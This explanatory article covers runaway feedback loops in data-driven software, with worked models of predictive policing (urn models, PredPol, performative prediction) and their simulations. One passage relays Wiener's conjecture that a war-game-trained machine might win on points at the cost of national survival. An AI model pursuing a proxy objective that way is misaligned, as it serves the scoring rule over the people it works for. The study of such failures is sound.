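# Runaway feedback loops in AI systems used in infrastructure, policing and military decisions

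## Feedback loops and when they run away

Police departments, operators of power and communication networks, and armed forces use software that predicts or recommends from data. People act on its output, and their actions often change the data it receives next. The usual example is predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will occur so that commanders can send patrols there. Officers sent to a district record the offences they see. Those records go into the database and raise the next forecast for that district, so more officers go there and record more offences. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe the extreme case, in which police keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the actual crime rate.

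A feedback loop exists when a system's output changes its later input. Engineers call this a closed loop, and its opposite an open loop. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Properties and Modeling of Feedback Systems* distinguishes the two by whether a controller uses measurements of its own output. A patrol map drawn once from old records and never redrawn would be open-loop. Its errors might be large, but they would stay the same size.

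Feedback is positive when it pushes further in the direction of the original change, and negative when it pushes back. A house thermostat provides negative feedback because it turns the heating up when the room is too cold and down when it is too warm. The terms don't mean good and bad, although some writers on algorithms confuse the two senses. Pagan and colleagues point to a survey that uses "negative" for a loop in which prison cuts people's access to finance and so raises reoffending. In the engineering sense, that loop is positive.

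Feedback loops can run away without a computer. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Ads* that many public agencies already follow an unwritten sequential decision algorithm, a procedure that picks each action based on earlier results. An environmental regulator with a limited number of inspectors, for example, has to decide how far to rely on past findings and how far to look somewhere new. Formalizing the procedure can even expose a harmful loop, they argue, because it leaves data that someone can check. It is therefore usually fairer to compare a loop that includes software with an older one that doesn't than to judge it alone.

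"Statistically driven software" covers programs whose behaviour comes from patterns in data more than from rules written by a programmer. A forecasting model estimates a future quantity, such as tomorrow's demand for electricity. A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as normal and faulty sensor readings. A ranking system puts candidates in order, such as city blocks by expected crime or possible military targets by priority, for an officer to approve or reject. The newest kind, the language-model agent, uses a text-generating model to choose steps and carries them out through other software. Several such programs can also act on one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a smart grid in which AI agents trade electricity and herding among them could make the market volatile. The scenario was constructed from existing research, not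 observed in an operating grid.

### Gain, saturation and delay

Whether a loop runs away depends mainly on its loop gain, the share of an error that comes back after one full turn. Call the initial error e and the gain g, and suppose that g stays constant. One turn returns ge, the next g²e, then g³e. If each return adds to what is already there, the total S consists of the original error plus g times the total itself. That gives S = e + gS, and so, for a gain from 0 up to but not including 1,

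S = e/(1 − g).

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the original error, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by 10. Near 1, small increases in gain have large effects. A gain of 0.95 multiplies the error by 20, and a gain of 0.99 by 100.

At a gain of 1, the error returns at full size on every turn, and the total grows without limit. At 1.1, each return is larger than the last. After 20 turns, the newest return is 6.7 times the size of the first error, and the running total is about 64 times its size. Runaway means growth like this, which continues until a physical limit or something outside the loop stops it.

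A feedback loop that settles and one that runs away are hard to tell apart over a short period. After three turns, the total error is 3.4 times the first error in a loop with a gain of 0.9, which settles, and 4.6 times in a loop with a gain of 1.1, which does not. That difference is easy to miss in noisy data. After 20 turns, the totals are 8.9 and 64 times the first error.

Constant gain is a simplification, because real quantities run into limits. Once a department with ten patrol cars has sent all ten to one district, further records from that district cannot raise the number. The loop has saturated, meaning its output no longer rises when its input does. Saturation ends the growth but leaves the error in place, in this case with the patrols as unevenly distributed as they can be. Pagan and colleagues note that saturation can stabilize a positive feedback loop, and that designers of signal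 amplifiers use such loops on purpose. They also write that positive feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, where doubling the input doubles the output. Even that seems too strong, because the sums above are linear and have positive feedback, yet they settle whenever the gain is below 1.

Negative feedback can also go wrong, by arriving late. Suppose a room is 1 degree too warm, and every hour the controller corrects the temperature by the full error it has measured. If the reading is current, the error disappears within the hour. If the reading is an hour old, the hourly error runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats, so the room swings between too warm and too cold indefinitely. The swings die away if the controller corrects only half the measured error, and grow if it corrects more than the full amount.

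Control engineers describe the general condition for instability in terms of phase, the position within a cycle. According to *Feedback loop*, a reference page from IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, a loop becomes unstable and oscillates if the phase shift accumulated around it reaches 180 degrees while the gain is still above 1. A shift of 180 degrees is half a cycle, so a push that should oppose the swing strengthens it instead. The same equipment can therefore give negative feedback to slow disturbances and positive feedback to fast ones.

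### Cascades and common causes

A cascade can look like a runaway feedback loop but has a different structure. One component's failure loads or misleads others until they fail too. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American power grids, defines cascading in its *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) as an uncontrolled, successive loss of system elements after an incident at any location. Cascades can also cross between infrastructures. Under a definition that appears in Fraunhofer's *Cascading Failure*, a disruption in one infrastructure makes a component fail in a second, and that failure then disrupts the second. Unlike a feedback loop, a cascade doesn't have to return to where it started, and each component may fail only once. The main measure of a cascade is how many further failures each failure causes.

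In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they share a fault, an input or a supplier. If ten control rooms run the same forecasting model and it handles heatwaves badly, all ten forecasts will be wrong on the same afternoon, even though none of the control rooms affected another.

Feedback loops, cascades and common-cause failures respond differently when a connection is cut. A loop stops feeding its own error if the path from output back to input is cut. Cutting the link between two neighbouring components stops a cascade at that point, unless it can spread by another route. Cutting links does not stop a common-cause failure, because the fault was in every component from the start. Actual events can mix these patterns. When a power cut disables a communication network that the grid's operators need, for example, the cascade has become a feedback loop.

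### From automatic control to machine learning

People worried about automated loops long before machine learning became an industry. In *Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener (1948), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave this worry an early mathematical form. He analysed a loop that subtracts a fraction λ of its output from an input X and passes the result through a motor with response A. The output is AX/(1 + λA), which has the same form as e/(1 − g), with −λA as the gain. Because A depends on the frequency of the signal, the formula accounts for delay as well as strength. Past a limit that depends on A and λ, the system goes into what Wiener called "unrestrained and increasing oscillation". His everyday example was a badly designed thermostat, and he compared its temperature swings to the tremor of a patient with damage to the cerebellum, who reaches for a cigarette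 and overshoots it on one side and then the other.

Wiener also counted people as parts of loops. A railway signalman who pulls a lever needs an indicator in the signal tower to know whether the switch moved, and he acts on what it shows. The loop therefore stays closed with a person in it, and that person adds their own gain and delay.

Wiener (1960) warned about this delay in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, arguing that a machine can escape its operators' control by acting faster than they do, even if it is no more intelligent. He wrote that "human action is a feedback action," so the power to switch a machine off is of little use to someone who learns too late that they should. He imagined the owner of an automated bottle factory who is bankrupt from a stock of unsalable bottles when he finds out that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also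 thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. Their makers would have to train them on war games because they could not use real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener reasoned from control theory and analogy. His evidence for learning machines came from game-playing programs, including a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. The passage on war was conjecture. The argument about delay needs far less evidence, since it holds for any automatic process that does its damage faster than a person can notice and respond.

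In machine learning, unlike in a thermostat, a system's output can change the rule that produces its later outputs. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers on the long-term cost of maintaining such systems, lists feedback loops among the risks. In a direct feedback loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through their effects on the world. For example, two programs may fill different parts of a web page, so that a change in either affects what users click on in the other. The paper also gives the example of two investment companies whose stock-market models react to each other's trades. A bug in one company's model can change what the other company buys, even though the models share no code.

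Sculley and colleagues regard hidden loops as a harder problem than direct loops. Direct loops are a statistical problem that researchers know how to study, and engineers can weaken them by choosing some actions at random or by setting aside data that the model cannot influence. Hidden loops may run between organisations that are unaware of each other. They can also arise inside one organisation when engineers use a model's output as a convenient input for something else without telling the people who maintain the model. Both types are harder to find when they work slowly, as happens when engineers rarely update a model. The paper draws on experience with live systems and contains no measurements of how often such loops occur or how large their gain is.

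### Five places where a decision can feed back

Pagan and colleagues then classified feedback loops by the part of the decision system they pass through. In their pipeline, the system measures some of a person's characteristics, a model makes a prediction, a decision follows, and the result may join the data for retraining. The decision can change five parts of this pipeline, and each gives one type of loop. The researchers checked these types against 24 recent papers and simulated each on an invented platform with 1,000 users in two groups, where a recommender decides whether to show a particular item.

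| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | One group shrank from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Users' interests polarized |
| Feature | The measured characteristics | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | An initial bias against one group disappeared |
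| Model | The data for retraining | A lender sees repayment only from people who got loans | Errors vanished quickly for one group and slowly for the other |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Predictions settled about 0.2 away from users' true interest |

The patrol example belongs in the row for the model loop, because police register crime mostly where they patrol. Several loops can operate at once, and they may push in different directions. The researchers discuss a model in which inspectors choose among sites, and incidents fall where they inspect and rise where they never go. They call this kind of loop adversarial, meaning that the people subject to the decisions react strategically to them. If patrols deter crime in this way, a negative loop through people's behaviour runs alongside the positive loop through crime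 records.

The feature loop is the one that reduced bias. At the start, the recommender underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation added accurate information about what users clicked on, and after 50,000 steps the bias was gone. This correction depends on accurate new information, which patrol records provide less readily because officers record more offences where more officers go.

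All five simulations settled rather than growing without limit, though some settled at a badly skewed point. In the sampling case, Pagan and colleagues stress that there was no initial bias against the shrinking group for the loop to amplify. The skew came from the loop acting on a difference in the groups' average interest in the item. The simulations used one invented platform with hand-picked settings, so they cannot show how common such outcomes are. They do show that a stable loop can do harm, which anyone looking only for explosive growth would miss.

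The feedback loops of most concern in policing, infrastructure and war take three routes. The first is through training data. A decision affects which events enter the records, and the next version of the model learns from those records, so each cycle takes as long as the interval between updates. The second is through a shared physical or communication network. One controller's action changes the load, voltage or traffic that another controller measures, which links the two in a hidden loop, and a cycle may finish before an operator has read the alarm. The third is through an opponent's responses. One side's software recommends a move, the other side responds, and the software treats the response as new evidence of a threat.

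## How patrol predictions learn from their own records

Patrol forecasts learn from police databases that contain both reported incidents, which residents or victims called in, and discovered incidents, which officers saw themselves. Patrol decisions influence later forecasts mainly through discovered incidents, since a resident can call from a street that no officer has visited.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) modelled a police force with one officer and two districts. They judged the model against the goal that each district's share of patrols should match its share of crime. This goal defines a correct allocation, so the model's errors can be measured, though a commander might reasonably prefer another goal, such as fewer serious crimes overall.

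### Two districts and one urn

Crime records can be modelled as an urn of coloured balls, with a red ball for each record from district A and a black ball for each record from district B. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back, so a district's chance of a patrol equals its share of the records. The department adds another ball of that colour only if the officer finds a crime.

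Mathematicians call an urn a Pólya urn when every draw adds a ball. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) uses it to illustrate positive feedback, in which "the rich get richer". In the patrol version, a draw adds a ball only on days when the officer finds something. If crime is equally common in both districts, this slows the process but doesn't change where it ends.

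If crime is equal in the two districts, the correct split of patrols is 50:50, and an officer who chose a district by coin toss each day would eventually collect records that matched it. The urn generally doesn't settle at that split. Its long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a Beta distribution, a family of probability curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. The curve's shape depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one of each, the curve is flat, so every final split is equally likely, and one run in five ends with at least 90% of patrols in a single district. With 60 red and 40 black, the final share of red averages 60%, and about two runs in three end between 55% and 65%. An old imbalance in the records therefore tends to become permanent, even though the districts have equal crime.

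The loop gain here is exactly 1, so on average a skew in the old records carries over to the new ones without growing or shrinking.

Nobody could detect this feedback from the records alone. Franchini (2025) points out in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* that an urn starting with one ball of each colour is equivalent to choosing a bias at random once, then independently tossing a coin with that bias for each record. So suppose feedback has pushed one city's records to an 80:20 split in favour of district A, while another city patrols evenly and has four times as much crime in district A. Both cities' records would have the same steady proportions and the same amount of noise.

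### Unequal rates, and the time they take

If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B, the correct split of patrols is 47.6% to 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the urn model, district B's share of patrols instead approaches 100% with probability 1. Each existing record in B leads to slightly more new records than each record in A, and this advantage compounds.

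The records approach that limit very slowly. On an average day, A's records grow in proportion to 0.10 times their current number, and B's in proportion to 0.11 times theirs. Each 1% of growth in A therefore goes with 1.1% of growth in B, so the ratio of B's records to A's rises as the 0.1 power of the factor by which A's records have grown. For the ratio to go from 1:1 to 9:1, A's records have to grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If each district started with ten records, that would take this officer, who finds a crime roughly every nine days, almost nine billion years.

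While the urn is small, chance can change the shares much faster than this drift does, because a few lucky finds in the first weeks shift all the later odds. But if old records are never removed, the urn soon grows large and each new record changes the shares less. Using the theorem to forecast what will happen in a real department therefore requires a further assumption that keeps the loop fast.

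To imitate the limited memory of PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting program, Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. Records then last about 100 days on average, and the small urn above settles at around 11 balls. Each turnover of the records multiplies the ratio of B to A by about 1.1, so the average drift from even to 9:1 takes 23 turnovers, or a little over six years. That time depends on the relative difference between the districts and on how quickly records expire, and barely on how many crimes officers find. A department that kept records for a month would reach 9:1 in about two years.

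With only 11 balls, chance usually decides the outcome first. Once a district's last record expires, the officer never returns there. A standard population genetics formula for how long chance takes to eliminate one of two competing variants gives an average of roughly two years. In more than a third of such runs, chance eliminates B, the district with more crime. Forgetting old records therefore makes the urn settle on one district faster, but removes the guarantee that it will be the right one. Ensign and colleagues knew of no theorem for the urn with forgetting and relied on simulation.

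How the department turns records into patrols also matters. An urn draw still sends some patrols to the district with fewer records. If the commander instead sent the officer each day to whichever district had more records, a lead of 51 to 49 on the first morning would send every patrol to the leading district, and no incident discovered later could reverse that lead.

### Adding what residents report

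Real databases also hold reports, which arrive from both districts wherever the officer is. Suppose crime rates are 0.1 in district A and 0.3 in district B, that reports and discoveries both follow these rates exactly, and that the forecast gives each kind of record a weight of one half. In the long run, A's share of patrols, x, has to equal A's share of the new records:

x = (0.05x + 0.05) / (0.35 − 0.1x)

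In the numerator, 0.05x comes from crimes the officer discovers in A, and 0.05 comes from residents' reports there. The denominator adds both kinds of record for both districts. Rearranging gives x² − 3x + 0.5 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is 0.177. District A therefore gets 17.7% of the patrols, although it has 25% of the crime.

The same calculation, which follows the general formula in the paper, gives these long-run shares for other weights:

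| Weight on discovered incidents | A's patrols, with rates of 10% and 11% | A's patrols, with rates of 10% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reports only) | 47.6% | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 46.4% | 17.7% |
| 0.9 | 37.6% | 4.7% |
| 1 (discoveries only) | 0% | 0% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents the complete takeover, because district A keeps adding records even when nobody patrols it. Reports weaken the runaway without removing it, as Ensign and colleagues stress, but the remaining error varies greatly. When crime rates are close and half the weight is on reports, the error is about one percentage point, too small to notice in practice. It becomes serious when rates differ widely or when most records come from patrols. The researchers add that forecasts are most useful when rates differ, since otherwise a department could split its patrols evenly.

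The mix of records depends on the type of crime. A burglary victim usually has a reason to call the police, while the buyer and seller in a drug sale do not. A forecast of drug offences would therefore be nearer the bottom of the table than a forecast of burglaries.

Franchini's review suggests why a short trial could miss the worst cases. If the chance that the next record comes from A is a straight-line function a + bx of A's current share x, with b below 1, the share tends towards a/(1 − b), which is the earlier formula for a loop with constant gain b. The gap between the current and final shares shrinks in proportion to the number of records raised to the power −(1 − b). With b at 0.9, collecting ten times as many records still leaves 79% of the gap. Stronger feedback can move the final share further from an unbiased one, and it also means that more records are needed to approach that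 final share.

### PredPol and the Oakland runs

PredPol borrows its mathematics from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. Its published formula gives the expected crime rate in an area at a given moment as

rate = μ + the sum, over all earlier incidents there, of a · ω · e^(−ω · age)

Here *μ* is the area's background rate, *age* is the time since each earlier incident, *ω* sets how fast an incident's influence fades, and *a* sets how strong that influence is. Each incident adds a total of *a* to the expected number of later incidents. If *a* is below 1, the long-run average rate is *μ*/(1 − *a*). The formula therefore has its own positive feedback loop, with gain *a*, which is meant to describe how crime leads to more crime.

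The program estimates μ, ω and a from incident records, without demographic data. It therefore predicts where incidents will be recorded, which may differ from where crimes will happen. If an officer goes back to the same block all week and finds something each day, the data show a cluster that looks like aftershocks. Earthquake data don't have this problem. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays the explanation that "you have seismographs everywhere", so instruments record an earthquake wherever it strikes.

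To see how large the effect might be with realistic numbers, Ensign and colleagues used data on drug crime in Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had assembled for an earlier simulation. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, with the area in second place, which had 379, and then with a randomly chosen area, which had 7. Their estimates of true crime, based on drug use, were much closer together: 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. By those estimates, the area with the most records should get 56.7% of patrols in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second, but it had 62% and 99% of the past records.

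The researchers ran the urn 1,000 times, each over 1,000 simulated days, with 1% of records expiring daily. When only discovered incidents counted, both pairs converged towards sending every patrol to the busiest area. Here 1,000 days is long enough for this to happen because the busiest area's rate is 31% above the second-busiest's, compared with 10% in the earlier example. Average drift alone would raise the busiest area's share from 62% to about 94% in that time.

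Giving equal weight to reported incidents reduced the error, but both pairs still settled on the wrong share. The long-run equation puts the busiest area's share at 59.9% in the first pair, three percentage points too high, and 65.9% in the second, five points too high. Errors of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreements about how to measure crime. The researchers suspected that the result came this close partly because they had assumed accurate reporting.

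They also ran Lum and Isaac's implementation of the PredPol algorithm 300 times over a simulated year. Each day it retrained on the previous 180 days of incidents, and the simulation sent police to one of the two areas at random, with probability proportional to its predicted rate. When the algorithm trained only on incidents that police discovered, its forecasts varied widely between runs and did not converge on the correct shares. So an algorithm with aftershocks and a training window shares the urn's basic fault, at least for two areas and simulated crime. Unlike the urn, its forecasts did not move steadily to 100%, but a year may be too short to show where each run would have ended.

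### Correcting for where the officer went

The urn model also suggests a correction. If the forecast sends an officer to district A on 90% of days and to district B on the other 10%, the officer will discover nine times as many incidents in A even when crime is equal. Ensign and colleagues therefore discard each discovered incident with a probability equal to the chance of a visit to its district, which is 90% for A and 10% for B. If one visit in ten uncovers a crime, the officer finds an average of nine crimes in A and one in B over 100 days. After discarding, the department keeps an average of 0.9 records from each district, which correctly shows equal crime.

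In the urn model, the department draws a second ball after each crime it finds and adds the new record only if the two balls differ in colour. If A's share of the balls is x, the chance of adding a record for A is x · λ_A · (1 − x), where λ_A is the crime rate in A. For B it is (1 − x) · λ_B · x. Both contain x and 1 − x, so new records arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates, whatever the mix of balls in the urn. For PredPol, the same filter screens records before they enter the program and doesn't change the program itself, so a police department could use it with software whose code it cannot see.

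The filter discards more than four in five records in the 90:10 example and would discard 98% at 99:1. Survey statisticians have a less wasteful method, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. They weight each observation by the inverse of its chance of entering the sample, so a record from a district with patrols on 10% of days counts ten times. Ensign and colleagues describe their filter as a version of this method that rejects records where Horvitz and Thompson would reweight them. Weighting keeps every record, but a single arrest in a district that police visit on 1% of days would count 100 times and could swing the next forecast. Neither method can correct for a district with no patrols, which is one reason to keep some patrols random.

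When the data include reports, the filter applies only to discovered incidents, because reports don't depend on where the officer was. The researchers also had to give full weight to reports from the district without a patrol, because the ordinary weighting underweighted that district's crime. With these changes, the urn runs appeared to converge on the correct shares, and the PredPol runs fluctuated around them with a good deal of noise.

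All of this assumes that police discover crime, and residents report it, at the true rate. The researchers call this one of their most crucial assumptions and cite considerable evidence against it. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but residents report 60% of it in one and 30% in the other. A forecast that used only reports, and so had no feedback from patrols, would still send two-thirds of the officers to the first district. Similarly, if officers stop and search people more readily in one district, they will discover more crime per visit there, and the filter will count the extra discoveries as more crime because it corrects only for how often police visit.

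In *Decision making with limited feedback* (2018), the same researchers treated patrols and reoffending forecasts as problems of learning from partial information. A court, for example, learns whether someone reoffends only if that person is released. The researchers gave what they described as the first algorithms with provable guarantees for these problems.

### Retraining as a loop with a measurable gain

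The urn model covers one kind of forecast, while *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a theory for any model that people retrain on data it has influenced. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. The paper's examples include traffic forecasts that redirect drivers and crime forecasts that guide patrols, which may deter crime.

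Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. After a department deploys the model, new data arrive, and they depend on θ. Someone then fits a new model to those data, deploys that, and so on. The theory uses three quantities to determine whether this process settles:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when θ changes by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance that one would have to shift the points of one to turn it into the other.
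- Smoothness, β, concerns the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimize. The slope of the loss changes by at most β when the data, or θ, move by one unit.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which that slope rises for each unit of θ. A larger γ means that the loss has a more sharply defined lowest point.

If θ changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the slope rises by at least γ per unit of θ, the lowest point of the loss shifts by at most εβ/γ. Retraining moves the model to that lowest point, so εβ/γ is an upper limit on the loop gain. If this ratio is below 1, every retraining brings the model closer to a single resting point, wherever it started. About 9 retrainings are enough to reduce the distance to that point to 1% of its initial value at a ratio of 0.5, and about 46 at 0.9.

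A small example shows how a forecast can settle or run away. Suppose θ is a forecast of the week's recorded offences, and the average number actually recorded is 10 + εθ, because a higher forecast brings more officers and more records. With half the squared error as the loss, β and γ both equal 1, and the gain is ε. Each retraining sets the new forecast to 10 + ε times the old one. With ε = 0.5, a forecast that starts at 10 goes to 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and settles at 20. With ε = 1.1, it goes to 21, 33.1 and 46.4, and passes 600 by the twentieth retraining. If patrols deter offences enough to outweigh the extra recording, ε is negative. With ε = −0.5, the forecast falls from 10 to 5, rises to 7.5, and eventually settles at about 6.7.

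Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their conditions is missing. Sharp cut-offs can prevent convergence because a small change in the forecast can cause a large change in the data. Suppose a department sends a patrol whenever the forecast chance of a crime is at least one half, and a patrol always prevents the crime. A forecast of 1 brings a patrol and no crime, so the retrained model forecasts 0. That forecast brings no patrol, the crime occurs, and the next model forecasts 1. The forecasts alternate for ever, and no single forecast would stay correct. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) reports the same limit of 1 for gradient descent, a common training method that adjusts a model in small steps instead of refitting it completely.

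### Accurate about a world it has changed

In the example that settles at 20, the model ends up forecasting 20 offences a week, and officers record 20 on average. An auditor who compared forecasts with records would find nothing wrong, although the figure would have been 10 without the feedback. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

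The urn's final state also meets this definition. If the department retrains only on incidents discovered in the latest period, again with rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, each retraining multiplies the ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A by 1.1, until practically all patrols are in B. Then no records come from A, the model forecasts no recorded crime there, and that forecast is right every day. Judged by its forecast errors, the process is a success even though the patrol allocation has run away.

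Stability also differs from what Perdomo and colleagues call performative optimality, which means having the lowest loss of any model after counting its own effect on the data. Their example is a coin whose bias is a fixed part μ plus a part that the model's own parameter adds with strength ε. The stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, these are 0.13 and 0.2, while the right value would be 0.1 if predictions had no effect on the coin. The optimal model exaggerates the bias because doing so makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A department that trained its software purely for accuracy, counting the software's own influence on the records, would be training it to make crime records predictable. Under suitable conditions the stable and optimal models are close, at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss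 changes with the data. But neither is necessarily close to the model that would fit a world without the software.

### Mixed data, high gain and several models

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if the model doesn't affect a fraction α of the data, the gain is multiplied by 1 − α. In policing, residents' reports could make up this fraction, provided that patrols don't change how often people call. In the example with ε = 1.1, a fraction of 20% lowers the gain to 0.88, so the forecast settles instead of diverging. However, it settles at about 83 offences, more than eight times the original 10.

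A gain near 1 also makes the resting point hard to estimate from limited data. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) gives a bound on the error of a repeatedly retrained model. The bound grows as 1/(1 − g), where g is the gain, and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the bound by five, so a department would need about 25 times as much data to bring it back to its earlier value.

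When the gain is above 1, simple retraining can fail, and a cleverer search for a stable model may not help. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that this search is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, and nobody knows a fast method for that. This holds even when the gain is barely above 1, the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly. The result applies to the worst case with many parameters. The one-parameter example with ε = 1.1 is easy to solve, but θ = 10 + 1.1θ gives a stable point of −100, which is meaningless as a number of offences. An engineer could instead raise γ artificially until the gain drops below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

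Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by using many models instead of one. They run a learning method whose average loss comes to match that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight, then pick at random among all the models it has produced. This mixture is stable however the predictions change the data, including when there are cut-offs. In the patrol example that alternated for ever, training on all past days instead of only the latest gives forecasts that approach one half from above and below. About half of these forecasts trigger a patrol, and no fixed forecast would do better on the resulting data.

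Farina and Perdomo present this as an explanation of why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops, by which they mean people repeatedly replacing a model because it no longer fits. Their guarantee concerns how well a model fits the data it generates, so it does not protect against records missing from one district, even when the model learns from its whole history, as the urn does.

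Several models can destabilize one another even if each would settle alone. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses a table to record how strongly each model's deployment can move each other model at its next retraining. The overall gain is the table's spectral radius, the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks each round. For example, a city police force and a county sheriff might use forecasting programs that share an incident database. If each program's own gain is 0.5, each would be stable alone. But if each also moves the other with a strength of 0.6, a disturbance that affects both equally returns at 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 times its size.

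Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point when the overall gain is below 1. For gains above 1, they constructed noisy cases in which every method that relies on each agency's own information keeps losing accuracy, and total losses grow in proportion to time over a limited period. They chose these cases to be bad, so a particular pair of agencies might do better. But neither agency could check from its own data whether the gain is below 1, because half of the table describes what its forecasts do to the other's.

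## What simulations, trials and deployments show about policing

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a forecasting algorithm on police records from Oakland. They first estimated drug crime without police data by combining a national survey on drug use with a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents that matches the city's demographics. By this estimate, the rate of drug use varied little across the city. But two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

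Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records and noted which grid squares it would have flagged for extra patrols on each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. The algorithm reproduced an imbalance already in the records. Feedback played no part, because the algorithm received the same historical records whichever squares it flagged.

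To test for a feedback loop, the researchers added 20% to the crimes observed in every flagged square and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between flagged squares and other squares then grew larger than in the unaltered data. The simulation demonstrates amplification, but it could not have produced unlimited growth in the records. Historical records supplied each day's crimes, so even a square that the algorithm flagged all year could gain no more than 20% in recorded crime.

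The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, points out that the study used no predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. Other critics doubted the estimates of drug use. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum and Isaac worked, defends the estimates but adds that the loop would appear even if they were wrong. That is correct, since the 20% test doesn't use the survey, but the test does depend on the 20% figure, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

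### All patrols to one district

*Bias in algorithms* (2022) describes two simulations of invented cities by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). In the first, two districts had equal crime, but one started with 80% of patrols. When the simulated department divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20:80, as the urn model would predict for a gain of 1. When it used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each piece of evidence as independent, the district that started with 80% had every patrol after about 40 weeks.

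FRA attributes the difference to the classifier's tendency to overreact to small or random differences. Any rule that turns a modest gap in records into a larger gap in patrols has this effect. Suppose a model uses only the latest discovered incidents and squares their ratio between the two districts to set the ratio of patrols. If both districts have equal crime, records split 60:40 lead to patrols split 69:31, and the new records split the same way. Patrols in the next two rounds split 84:16 and 96:4.

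The 40-week figure applies to one uneven starting division of patrols. When patrols started out evenly divided, the classifier still ended up sending them all to one district, but which one was random. Each district received all the patrols in five of ten runs. Some runs took 75 weeks to reach that point, and one took more than 400. The simpler proportional rule could also produce a runaway loop, but only when crime differed between the districts and residents reported about a tenth of it or less.

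In the second simulation, FRA used an earthquake-style model like PredPol's on 25 neighbourhoods and sent most patrols to the five with the highest forecasts. Crime was equal everywhere, but five neighbourhoods started with 50% more recorded crime. Over the first year, the feedback loop raised forecasts for those five and lowered them for the others, widening the initial gap. In the second year, the gap held steady apart from random fluctuations.

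FRA's simulations assumed that a police visit makes officers five times as likely to detect a crime and that no person could overrule the forecasts. The agency stresses that real commanders would question the forecasts, and that it built the simulations to study feedback loops in general rather than to evaluate policing software. The results show what a feedback loop can do without human oversight, but not how often real police departments let one run that way.

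### Bias without a patrol loop

Forecasts can be wrong even when patrols have no influence on the data. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested this with simulated crime in Bogotá. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their method. The researchers generated crimes with a self-exciting model, the type that PredPol uses, and removed some to match each district's victimization rate in surveys. They then removed more, according to how often victims in each district report crimes, and trained two forecasting models on the rest, one of them a simple moving average. Both predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims report crimes less often. The simulation included no patrols, so the error came entirely from the reports.

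Bogotá was a realistic setting for this test. *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos, 2018) had already described putting a self-exciting model into partial use there.

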